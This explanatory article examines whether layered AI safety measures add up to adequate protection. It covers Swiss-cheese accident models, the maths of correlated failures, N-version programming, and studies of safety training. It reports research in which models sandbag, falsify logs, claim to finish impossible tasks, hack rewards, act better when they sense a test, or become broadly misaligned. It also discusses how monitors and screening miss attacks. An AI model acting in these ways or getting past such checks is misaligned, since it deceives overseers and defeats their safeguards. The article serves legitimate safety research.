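# Defense in depth for superhuman AI: can several inadequate alignment techniques add up to adequate safety?

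## What is defense in depth, and why is it proposed for AI alignment?

Defense in depth means using several safeguards against the same harm, so that if one fails, another can still prevent it. Armed forces and the nuclear industry used the term long before AI researchers did. In AI safety, it describes how developers currently try to keep powerful systems from doing harm. They train a system to behave well, test it before release, monitor it in use, limit what it can access, and keep people ready to stop it. They combine these measures because every known technique for making AI systems behave as intended fails under some conditions, and the measures they add to compensate sometimes fail too.

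### Basic terms

Each safeguard in defense in depth is a layer. A layer can be a training method, a test, or a program that reads an AI system's commands and blocks the suspicious ones.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. A system is misaligned when it pursues aims or acts in ways that its developers did not intend and would reject. For example, a programmer might ask an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) to fix a program that fails its tests, and the agent might delete the tests instead.

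AI companies define misalignment differently. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* includes any behavior that is out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), uses a narrower definition, under which a system is misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. For example, it might give confident answers that it knows are wrong but that survive human scrutiny. An agent that burns out a power line because it did not know the line needed maintenance has only made a mistake under this definition, and Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most such mistakes. The narrower definition covers the hardest case for safeguards, since a system that knows its action is unwanted may also know which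 checks the action has to get past.

A superhuman AI is a system that outperforms the best humans at most intellectual tasks, including overseeing it. Such a system might write a program whose flaws no human reviewer could find. A mild form of this problem has existed for some years. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors.

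A failure mode is a condition under which a safeguard has a non-negligible chance of failing. Casper and colleagues describe researchers who trained a robotic hand to grasp an object and had people judge its attempts from two-dimensional images. The hand learned to move into the viewers' line of sight to the object instead of toward the object, because the viewers could not tell the difference. The safeguard was human judgment, and its failure mode was the missing depth in the images.

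A deceptively aligned system behaves well during training and testing because doing so serves aims its developers would reject. For example, a system that aims to acquire computing power might answer every test question perfectly because a bad answer would lead its developers to retrain it. Its test results would look just like those of an aligned system.

### The Swiss-cheese model

The usual picture of defense in depth, the Swiss cheese model, comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester who studied human error. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) shows the parts of an organization as planes standing one behind the other, with the defences last; the comparison to cheese came later. Reason argued that accidents in well-defended technologies need several causes, each necessary and none sufficient, which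 together open a "trajectory of opportunity" through all the defences.

Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, a history of the Swiss cheese model, trace its first version to a pub in 1987, where the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes and James Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, an Australian air-safety investigator, suggested the cheese image in the early 1990s. The best-known version is from Reason (2000), in *Human error*, an article for doctors. In it, each safeguard is a slice of cheese and each weakness is a hole that keeps opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and a hazard passes through them all.

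AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a page by the US government's agency for healthcare quality, applies the model to surgery on the wrong side of the body. One slice is a convention for marking left and right on X-rays and other scans. Another is the rule that the surgeon signs the correct site when first meeting the patient. A third is a check in the operating room, where staff review the medical record and look for the surgeon's mark.

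Reason gave two explanations for the holes. Active failures are the errors and violations of people in direct contact with the system, such as pilots or control-room operators. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and rule-writers built in earlier and that may lie dormant for years. Reason thought latent conditions deserved more attention. He cited an American nuclear-industry body's analysis of 180 reports of significant events at power plants from 1983 and 1984, which found 387 root causes. By Reason's count, at least 92 percent were man-made, but operators had initiated only about 8 percent. Most of the others came from maintenance or from decisions by management.

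At Chernobyl, operators disabled several layers of defence in order to carry out one test. The test plan required them to switch off the emergency core cooling system. The reactor then entered an unfamiliar and increasingly unstable state, and the operators, who had to improvise, disabled its remaining defences as well. Reason remarked that many accidents in complex systems begin this way, with operators turning off protections for the sake of something that seems sensible at the time. The layers failed because the operators were pursuing a single goal, rather than because holes in them happened to line up, and another layer that the operators could switch off might have been disabled too.

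The model is seriously limited as a guide to how much safety a set of layers provides, because it depicts how accidents happen and contains no probabilities. Reason wrote that in a highly protected system the chance of one isolated act getting through every defence is "vanishingly small", but he gave no number and no method for finding one. In a passage that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, he later conceded that no decisive experiment could refute the model, and added that he had never meant it as a scientific model of that kind. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, went further, criticising the model for what she read as its assumptions that the barriers are independent and that chance plays some part in whether the holes line up. Larouzee and Le Coze defend the model as a picture that people from different professions can share. They note that its critics mostly attack the simplified drawing of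 2000 and ignore earlier versions, one of which has a separate path for management decisions that weaken the barriers directly. This defence is fair to Reason, but it does not make the diagram useful for estimating the level of risk.

The Swiss cheese model has had mixed success even as a shared picture. Larouzee and Le Coze report a survey of health professionals who were comfortable with the model. Most knew that a slice was a barrier and a hole a failure, and most thought that fixing a hole would make the system safer. Few chose adding a barrier, which is the central idea of defense in depth.

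Adding defences can also make human operators less effective as a safeguard. Reason wrote in 1990 that elaborate defences make a system opaque to the people who control it and, for much of the time, leave them little to do except monitor it.

### What a layer does, and when it adds something

Some layers prevent bad behavior from arising, while others detect it, contain its effects or respond to it. Reason's examples of engineered defenses include an alarm, which detects a problem, a physical barrier, which contains it, and an automatic shutdown, which responds to it.

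Suppose an AI agent inside a company tries to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an outside server. Better safety training might have kept it from trying. A monitor (a program, model or person that checks the agent's activity) might notice the attempt. If the agent's machine has no outside connection, the attempt fails whether or not anyone notices. An engineer who receives an alert can shut the agent down, check what else it has done and withdraw its access.

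These jobs depend on each other to different degrees. Detection and response need each other, because an engineer cannot act on an alert that never came, and a monitor stops nothing if nobody reads its alerts. For most purposes, a monitor and the person who answers its alerts are one layer, even if a diagram shows them as two. Containment can work without detection or response, but it has the most obvious drawback, since an agent that can reach nothing can do little useful work.

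Copying an existing layer helps against random lapses, but catching errors that the copies would share takes a different kind of safeguard. Ten more people judging the robotic hand would have made up for one judge's inattention, but all of them would have looked at the same flat images and missed the same thing. A camera at another angle would have added new information. Similarly, in the surgical example, a check that looked only for the surgeon's mark would repeat any error in the marking, while reading the medical record as well adds a separate source. Casper and colleagues note that human raters can share mistakes, such as a preference for evasive answers, and that replacing people with AI raters can introduce correlated failures that people do not have. Shah and colleagues apply the same reasoning to testing, and want the team that attacks a set of safeguards to be separate from the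 team that builds it, to reduce the risk of shared blind spots.

### How the idea entered AI safety

In AI research, the case for layers grew out of the known faults of single techniques. Casper and colleagues call for "multiple layers of protection from failures", crediting a 2021 overview of safety research by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The Casper paper lists what can go wrong with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which by 2023 had become the main way of shaping a language model's behavior before release. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and training then adjusts the first model to score well with the second.

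Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better versions of the method could fix, and fundamental ones, which would remain in any version. Careless raters are a tractable problem. The fundamental problems include people's inability to judge difficult work well and the gap between what is good and what people approve of, which a model can learn to exploit. If no improvement to RLHF removes these problems, developers must either avoid it or compensate with other measures. Casper and colleagues list several, including training against deliberately hostile inputs, evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do), and interpretability (the study of a model's internal computation). They caution that passing an evaluation does not prove a model is safe, and that explaining AI behavior in terms humans can understand is an unsolved problem.

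They also observe that because RLHF optimizes for human approval, many of its failures will tend to be ones that people struggle to notice. This is also a problem for the layered approach, because a human reviewer serving as the next layer is at a disadvantage in catching those failures.

The main alternative to layering is to look for one method good enough to rely on by itself, such as a training procedure mathematically guaranteed to produce an aligned system. Shah and colleagues accept that some approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but doubt these will be ready in time, since they find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI systems by 2030. They prefer measures that developers can apply quickly to systems they already know how to train.

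This preference rests on an assumption that Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity, which is that general capabilities will not make large sudden jumps as developers add computing power and research. If so, developers can test their safeguards on each generation of systems and fix them before the next. If a single step led from chatbots to a system that could replace all human economic activity, Shah and colleagues think it very likely that some major problem would arise that no one had foreseen. People who favor the search for a single solution can object to this reliance on continuity, because safeguards tuned on weaker systems are not guaranteed to work on stronger ones. The two approaches are compatible, however. Casper and colleagues include theoretical guarantees "where possible" among the measures they ask for, and a method with a partial guarantee would make an unusually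 good layer.

### A standard strategy

Defense in depth is one of five core principles in OpenAI's statement on safety, which takes the idea from aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles. OpenAI thinks it likely that no single intervention is the solution, so it uses several layers. It trains models to hold safety values, handle conflicting instructions, stay reliable under uncertainty and resist hostile inputs. Outside the model, it adds monitoring, information security and intelligence gathering from public sources. OpenAI claims that combining these layers makes an alignment failure less likely to get through, but does not say by how much.

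Google DeepMind's plan against misalignment has two lines of defense. Developers first try to build an aligned model through better oversight and training. In case that fails, they also monitor the model and restrict its access, much as a computer-security team would with an untrusted insider. In Reason's accidents, such as those at reactors, nothing was looking for holes in the defenses, but Shah and colleagues regard a misaligned AI as an adversary. Their plan covers systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to future work.

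In *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found that AI developers were adopting defense in depth. They illustrated it with a Swiss-cheese diagram whose four slices are training, deployment measures such as output filters, monitoring after deployment, and the resilience of society at large. In the caption, they write that current techniques "are all flawed" but that layering them can still offer much stronger protection. Their evidence for the flaws is more specific than their evidence for the protection. In tests that developers reported, attackers who had ten tries at planting hostile instructions in a model's input succeeded about half the time. Bengio and colleagues report important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use. Some of the measures they list also have little bearing on misalignment.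 For example, a watermark helps people trace a text to an AI system but does not stop an agent from acting against its developers.

OpenAI describes layering as an arrangement in which all the defenses would have to fail before an incident could occur. This is true whenever each layer could stop the harm by itself, but how often all the layers fail depends on whether their failures are independent. If they are, the small probabilities multiply into a much smaller one, but if one condition defeats every layer, the stack is no safer than its best layer. A safeguard is adequate for a given use when the remaining risk is low enough to accept. No single layer meets that standard today for a system that could do severe harm. It is an open question whether several inadequate layers can together reduce the risk enough, including when the system is more capable than the people who build and monitor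 it.

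## How much protection do several imperfect layers give?

Layers are independent if the failure of some does not change the chance that the others fail. The joint failure rate of independent layers (the rate at which all of them fail in the same case) is the product of their separate failure rates. Two independent safeguards that each miss one harmful action in ten will both miss one in a hundred, and a third of the same quality lowers that to one in a thousand.

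Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the protection from combining techniques depends heavily on whether they fail independently. Ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent. If their failures are perfectly correlated, so that each fails exactly when the others do, they fail together 10 percent of the time, and nine of the ten add nothing. The ten techniques can therefore be a hundred million times safer than a single technique that fails 1 percent of the time, or ten times less safe, depending on how correlated their failures are.

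Whether or not the layers fail independently, their joint failure rate is the first layer's failure rate, multiplied by the second layer's failure rate among the cases the first missed, multiplied by the third layer's failure rate among the cases both missed. If the layers share weaknesses, these later rates are higher than the layers' ordinary failure rates, because cases that get past one layer tend to be difficult for the next. The later rates can also be lower, and two layers that never miss the same case never fail together. The joint failure rate cannot exceed the failure rate of the best layer, so an extra layer never lets more harm through, provided it does not weaken the others.

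All these rates have to refer to the same kind of threat. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, illustrate this with invented figures for an insurance company's AI assistant. If a user types in a hostile instruction, the model refuses it 60 percent of the time, an input filter catches 70 percent, and an output filter catches 50 percent, so 6 percent get through all three. If someone hides the instruction in a document the assistant retrieves, the input filter hardly helps, and 42 percent get through. If a user asks for a file they have no right to see, the same three layers stop nothing, and only a separate control on document access helps.

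### A common cause sets a floor

In most real sets of layers, failures are probably partly correlated. For instance, three layers might each fail in 10 percent of cases, with a common cause defeating all three in 5 percent of cases. Darapaneni and colleagues give an example of such a cause. If an input filter cannot read Telugu written in Latin letters, the output filter probably cannot read it either.

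Each layer's 10 percent includes the 5 percent of cases in which the common cause is present. The other half of its failures must come from the remaining 95 percent of cases, so in those cases it fails at a rate of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3 percent. If the layers are independent in the absence of the common cause, the joint failure rate is:

0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 / 0.95)³ ≈ 0.0501

The layers fail together in about 5.01 percent of cases, fifty times the 0.1 percent that the product rule would give. A fourth layer of the same kind lowers this only to about 5.001 percent. In general, if a common cause is present in a share *c* of cases, and each of *n* layers otherwise fails independently at a rate *q*, the joint failure rate is *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*ⁿ. Adding layers that are vulnerable to the same cause shrinks the second term toward zero but does not change *c*, so the joint failure rate cannot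 fall below *c*.

The extra layers add so little protection because they tend to fail when the earlier ones do. The second layer fails 10 percent of the time overall, but 53 percent of the time when the first has failed. When both have failed, the third fails 95 percent of the time, because nearly all of those cases involve the common cause.

If a developer tested each of these layers separately, each would stop 90 percent of harmful cases, just as independent layers would. The difference shows up only if the developer runs all the layers on the same cases and counts how many get past every one.

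Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails more often but shares fewer weaknesses with the others. In the three-layer example above, adding a fourth layer that fails 30 percent of the time, but independently of the common cause and the other layers, would cut the joint failure rate from 5.01 percent to about 1.5 percent. The fourth layer that fails 10 percent of the time but shares the common cause barely changes the joint rate. Dung and Mai also compare seven alignment techniques and tentatively find that many share failure modes.

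### How engineers measure common causes

Engineers have used calculations of this kind for decades. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* traces the first guideline on modeling common causes to a 1975 American study of reactor safety. The simplest method, the beta-factor model, attributes a fraction β of a component's failures to common causes and treats the rest as independent, as ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains. According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, the model also assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group. For *n* redundant components that each fail with a small probability *p*, the probability that all of them fail is then roughly β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ. In the example of the three layers, β was one half.

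Even a small β matters when the components are reliable. Suppose a plant has two pumps, either of which can do the job, and each fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If their failures were independent, both would fail once in a million attempts. If only 1 percent of each pump's failures have a shared cause, both fail about once in 91,000 attempts, eleven times as often. The more reliable each pump is, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from common causes.

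The 1 percent is realistic for pumps. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate failure probabilities from records of failures at American nuclear plants. They use a refinement of the beta-factor model that separately counts events that disable two components, three components and so on. When a motor-driven pump in a group of two fails to start, the chance that the same event disables both is about 1.1 percent. That chance rises to about 3.5 percent for environmental causes, such as debris or an abnormal temperature, and about 1.9 percent for human causes, such as poor maintenance.

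These estimates are based on long records. The database that Ma and colleagues use lists 405 common-cause events from 1997 to 2020. The number fell from about 33 a year to about 3 a year over that period, and Ma and colleagues warn that the scarcity of events will make future estimates harder. Developers who wanted a β for AI safeguards could not infer it from a β for pumps, and they would find it much harder to estimate from records, since many of the safeguards are only a few years old and change from one generation of models to the next.

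### Failure per action and failure per model

A 0.1 percent failure rate can mean very different risks, depending on whether it applies to each action or to the model as a whole.

Suppose an AI agent has a 0.1 percent chance of doing something harmful each time it acts, and its actions are independent. Over 10,000 actions, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995 percent. That chance passes 50 percent after about 700 actions. To keep the risk over 10,000 actions below 1 percent, developers would have to reduce the rate to about one in a million per action.

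Three independent layers that each miss 10 percent of harmful actions would be just enough, because together they would miss only one harmful action in a thousand. With the common cause from the earlier example, they would miss one harmful action in twenty. Over 10,000 actions, the chance that at least one harmful action gets through would then be about 39 percent, even if the common cause occurred independently for each action.

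Suppose instead that training has a 0.1 percent chance of producing a model with aims its developers would reject, and that such a model would do harm at every opportunity. The average rate of harm over many models and actions could be the same as before, but out of 1,000 models trained this way, about 999 would never do harm and one would do harm throughout. Using a model for longer does not make it more likely to have the flaw. But if it has the flaw, every copy has it too, and it affects every action, so a thousand copies do not provide a thousand independent chances of good behavior.

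If an agent makes random mistakes, 10,000 actions without harm are good evidence that its mistakes are rare. They are weaker evidence that a model isn't deceptively aligned, because a deceptively aligned model might also act harmlessly while it waits for a better opportunity. Dung and Mai's 10 percent is the chance that a whole technique fails to make a system safe. That kind of failure is closer to a flaw in the model than to a mistake in one action.

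Repeated attempts can help the defender or the attacker. If a monitor misses each harmful action with a probability of 10 percent, independently of the others, a model that tries five times gets all five past the monitor once in 100,000 cases. If the monitor can never recognize that type of action, all five attempts succeed. Repetition makes a small chance of success much larger for an attacker who needs to succeed only once. In the tests described in the supplement to the International AI Safety Report, attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time. If their tries had been independent, a chance of about 7 percent per try would have produced that result.

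### False alarms and screening

Each layer that can block harmful actions will also block some harmless ones. If five independent layers each wrongly block 1 percent of harmless actions, together they block about 4.9 percent (1 − 0.99⁵). For an agent on a task of 100 actions, the chance of at least one wrongful interruption rises from 63 percent with one layer to more than 99 percent with five.

Independence makes this problem worse. If all five layers wrongly blocked the same 1 percent of harmless actions, the total would still be 1 percent. Diverse layers are less likely to miss the same attacks, but they also tend to raise different false alarms, which add up.

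Harmful actions are presumably rare, which makes the alarms hard to use. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, the five layers produce about 4,900 false alarms for every harmful action they could catch, so a reviewer has little reason to expect the next alarm to be real. People may also switch off protections that keep interrupting their work, as happened at Chernobyl.

Developers can reduce false alarms by screening in stages, with each stage examining only what the previous one flagged. A program that needs little compute might scan everything an agent does, a more capable model might examine the actions the program flags, and a person might read only the cases the model passes on. This saves a great deal of work, but each added stage makes harm more likely to get through, because a miss at any stage is enough. Adding redundant layers has the opposite effect, because any one of them can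 stop the harm.

If the three stages catch 95, 90 and 90 percent of the harmful actions that reach them, together they catch 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 77 percent. That is less than any of them would catch alone. As independent redundant layers, the same three safeguards would catch 99.95 percent. Likewise, if a monitor detects 90 percent of harmful actions and an engineer responds to 90 percent of its alerts in time, together they stop 81 percent.

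A third option is to block an action when at least two of the three safeguards flag it. The table compares the arrangements, assuming that the safeguards are independent, catch 95, 90 and 90 percent of harmful actions, and each wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless ones.

| An action is blocked if | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| any safeguard flags it (redundancy) | 99.95% | 3% |
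| at least two flag it (voting) | 98.1% | 0.03% |
| all three flag it (screening) | 77% | 0.0001% |

Correlated mistakes do less damage in a screening sequence than among redundant layers. If the misses of the three safeguards in the table overlapped as much as possible, screening would catch 90 percent of harmful actions, the rate of its weakest stages. If the misses never overlapped, it would catch only 75 percent. Redundancy and voting work best when the safeguards make different mistakes. Voting has a long history in software, where researchers have tested whether separately written programs make different mistakes.

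### Twenty-seven programs

In N-version programming, several people or teams write separate programs from the same specification. A computer runs all of them on each input and acts on the majority answer. The idea came from hardware, where spare parts greatly improve reliability. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, point out that hardware designers could mostly assume that parts wear out independently and do not share design faults. Programs fail because of design mistakes rather than wear, so the method works well only if different programmers make different mistakes.

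*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption directly. Students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, all from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. The system had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted, and each got a different set of tests so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

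They then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which they had good reason to trust. The students' programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than 0.1 percent of the inputs.

Given their individual failure rates, two or more of the programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs if they had failed independently. This happened on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

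The published counts also show how much a second program would have helped. On average, a single program failed on about 702 inputs in a million, and a pair of programs failed together on about 13. If their failures had been independent, the average for pairs would have been about 0.4. A second program that could correct the first would have reduced failures by a factor of about 54, a large improvement, but with independent failures the factor would have been about 1,900. Choosing the two programs from different universities would have helped only slightly, since such pairs failed together on about 11 inputs in a million.

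Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the students' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry rather than to the specification.

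The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. However, the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others. Knight and Leveson said their result might not extend to other programs. They also said N-version programming could still be useful, but might be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. After analyzing the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent correlated failures.

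N-version programming was expensive because each version cost about as much as the first. Language models have made additional versions cheaper, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with generating many versions of a program. If one model writes them all, there is less reason to expect independent faults than there was when 27 students wrote the versions.

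### Why separate work leads to shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee's model explains how programs can fail together even when their authors never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others. Imagine all the programs that competent programmers might write for a task, and let θ be the share of them that fails on a particular input. If θ is 0.2 for some input, then two programs chosen at random will both fail on it with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or θ². To get the overall rate at which both fail, one averages θ² over all the inputs that occur in use:

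average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the product rule. The second is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs and is never negative. Programs chosen this way therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

They compare this to tossing two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40 percent of the time, and under another, 60 percent. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, so the product rule gives a 25 percent chance of two tails. The true chance is 26 percent, even though neither coin affects the other.

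The effect is much larger when a few cases are very hard. Suppose a tenth of cases are difficult, and a safeguard fails in 55 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest, so that it fails in 10 percent of cases overall. The table shows how often several such layers fail together, compared with independent layers and with layers that share the common cause from the earlier example. In every column, each layer fails 10 percent of the time.

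| Layers | Independent | Common cause in 5% of cases | A tenth of cases are hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% | 3.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% | 1.68% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.001% | 0.92% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.000% | 0.025% |

Each new layer here still has a 45 percent chance of stopping a hard case, so the overall failure rate keeps falling as layers are added. But it falls slowly, and ten layers all fail together in about one in 4,000 cases instead of one in ten billion.

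Eckhardt and Lee worked through similar examples for programs that vote. They had to invent the distribution of difficulty across inputs because there was little evidence on it. In one example, a program fails on average in 2 out of 10,000 cases, and even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of the programs to fail. Getting the system's failure rate below one in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but seventeen under Eckhardt and Lee's model.

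Adding programs to a voting system also can't reduce its failure rate below a certain level. If more than half of the possible programs fail on some input, adding programs makes it more likely that the wrong ones will outvote the right ones. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the system worked best with seven programs and became slightly worse with more. Redundant layers avoid this problem because any layer that recognizes the harm can stop it, even if all the others miss it. The only failures that adding layers can't prevent are those that defeat every possible layer.

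Improving the layers can make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that improve through debugging, and examines how testing makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. If the developers of three AI safeguards all used the same collection of known attacks to find and fix flaws, each safeguard would improve. But the attacks that still succeeded would tend to be ones missing from the collection, and those might defeat all three safeguards.

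For AI safeguards, the hard cases probably include harm that looks like ordinary work, such as a security flaw that could pass for an honest programming mistake. A test, an AI monitor and a human reviewer might all miss it, even if different companies built the test and the monitor, and the reviewer knew nothing about either. The calculations above also assume hard cases arrive at random, but an adversary would look for them.

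## What do safety training and evaluations catch, and what do they miss?

Safety training and evaluations are closely connected layers, because developers often use the failures that an evaluation finds to decide what to train next.

### What safety training rewards

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. Developers then shape the model's behavior with further training, called post-training. The main methods differ in who judges the model's answers and by what standard.

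RLHF uses human ratings, which a reward model learns to imitate. As Casper and colleagues formalize it, training then adjusts the original model to maximize:

average over the model's outputs *x* of [*r*(*x*) + *λ*(*x*)]

Here *r*(*x*) is the reward model's score for an output, and *λ*(*x*) is a correction, such as a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behavior. The method rewards whatever the raters would probably have approved of. Developers therefore don't have to define good behavior in a formula, since people can often recognize a good answer they could not have written.

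A second method, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 as constitutional AI, replaces most of the human raters with an AI model. Developers write down principles, such as that an answer should not help anyone commit a crime, and the rating model uses them to compare answers. The rest works much as in RLHF. This method is cheaper than human rating and makes the standard explicit, but it rewards answers that the rating model rates as compliant, so any blind spot in that model affects every rating.

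A third method trains a model to reason about a written specification of how it should behave. OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment. Developers first train the model on examples of recalling the relevant rules and applying them to the request in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). A judge model with access to the specification then scores new answers, and developers train the model further to raise its scores. A model trained this way may be able to work out how a rule applies to cases the examples didn't cover. However, this training still rewards answers that look compliant to the judge.

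### Good aims and good performance

In all three methods, the reward depends on the model's outputs. Suppose model A aims to help its users, while model B is deceptively aligned and helps them only so that it stays in use. If they give the same answers to every training question, they get the same reward, and training will not turn B into A. Adding questions helps only if B answers some of them differently from A.

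A high reward is therefore not enough to establish that a model has good aims, but it doesn't follow that training tends to produce models like B. A model's aims also depend on what it learned from its initial training and on which patterns are easier to learn, and a well-behaved model may well have good aims.

Scoring the chain of thought as well as the answer can catch B if its reasoning gives it away, but a model can also learn to write reasoning that scores well. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) warns that training against a model's chain of thought may make the model better at avoiding detection.

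The problem can also occur in less dramatic forms when a model has no hidden aims. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, which leads people to rate them more highly. They also cite a study in which people missed security vulnerabilities that an AI coding assistant had introduced. If raters miss such flaws during training, the model gets the same reward for insecure code as for secure code.

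### Training against scheming

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, tried to train models not to scheme. A model schemes when it covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. They measured scheming by counting covert actions, such as hiding or distorting information that mattered to the task.

The tests gave models a reason to act covertly. In one, an agent learns that scoring too well on a set of questions will have an undesirable consequence, such as losing some of its abilities, and may answer badly on purpose. In another, the agent has to log values that exceed a limit, and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. In a third, the agent gets an impossible programming task, and can either admit that it's impossible or claim to have finished.

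OpenAI used deliberative alignment to train versions of its models o3 and o4-mini on a short specification that prohibited covert action. Afterwards, the models took covert actions much less often, including in situations unlike those used in training, but they did not stop altogether.

It is hard to tell how much of this improvement would carry over to real use, because the trained models also remarked more often that they were being tested. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that covert behavior increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. So some of the good behavior depended on the model's belief that it was in a test. The training may also have made the models more honest, but the fall in covert actions alone doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

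Safety training can reduce misaligned actions in one test and increase them in another. OpenAI compared the released version of o3, which did not receive the anti-scheming training, with an earlier version from late in its capability training, before any safety training. From the earlier version to the released one, misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent of samples in the log test, but rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent in the test that rewards deliberate underperformance. A developer who had run only the log test would have concluded that safety training had nearly eliminated misaligned actions.

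OpenAI also counted how often the model reasoned about how its work would be graded or overseen, which it calls metagaming. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of samples, and misaligned actions fell too. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had just stopped writing down its reasoning about grading and oversight. In the impossible programming task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1 to 58.3 percent.

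### How narrow training can cause broad misalignment

Training can also cause problems in areas it did not target. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write code with security flaws without warning the user. The trained models sometimes gave dangerous advice in conversations unrelated to code, and some wrote that AI should enslave humans. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The models seem to have learned from the apparent intent behind the code as well as from the code itself.

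Later work found that ordinary training can have a similar effect. It often gives models opportunities for reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the intended task, such as by making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model information about such tricks, then trained it in environments Anthropic used for its real models. The model learned to cheat and also became misaligned in other ways. Standard safety training on chat-like prompts then made it behave well in chat-like tests, but not when it worked as an agent.

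In this case, the safety training covered only conversations, so a developer who also tested only conversations would have found nothing wrong. MacDiarmid and colleagues found the remaining misalignment because they tested the model on a kind of work the training had left out.

Broad misalignment of this kind is not inevitable. OpenAI ran some of the same tests on o3 during its capability training and found no misaligned answers. It also found none of the misaligned personas, such as a "bad boy", that researchers had seen in the reasoning of some emergently misaligned models. But o3 rarely succeeded at reward hacking during that training, so the result doesn't show what would have happened if it had succeeded often.

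### Automated researchers and ten known failures

Developers can correct a failure much more easily once they can measure it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could correct such failures without human guidance. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs), reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to correct the failures in small open models.

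For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score from a separate program. The score was a geometric mean across three to five public tests, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve the model on even one test. The agents could not see the test questions, copy answers from a stronger model or use a method that clearly reduced the model's general ability.

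The best methods improved behavior on all ten failures. They also worked on a test hidden from the agents and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and improved almost all the results in simulated conversations with an AI auditor. But optimizing for a single test did not produce improvements that generalized.

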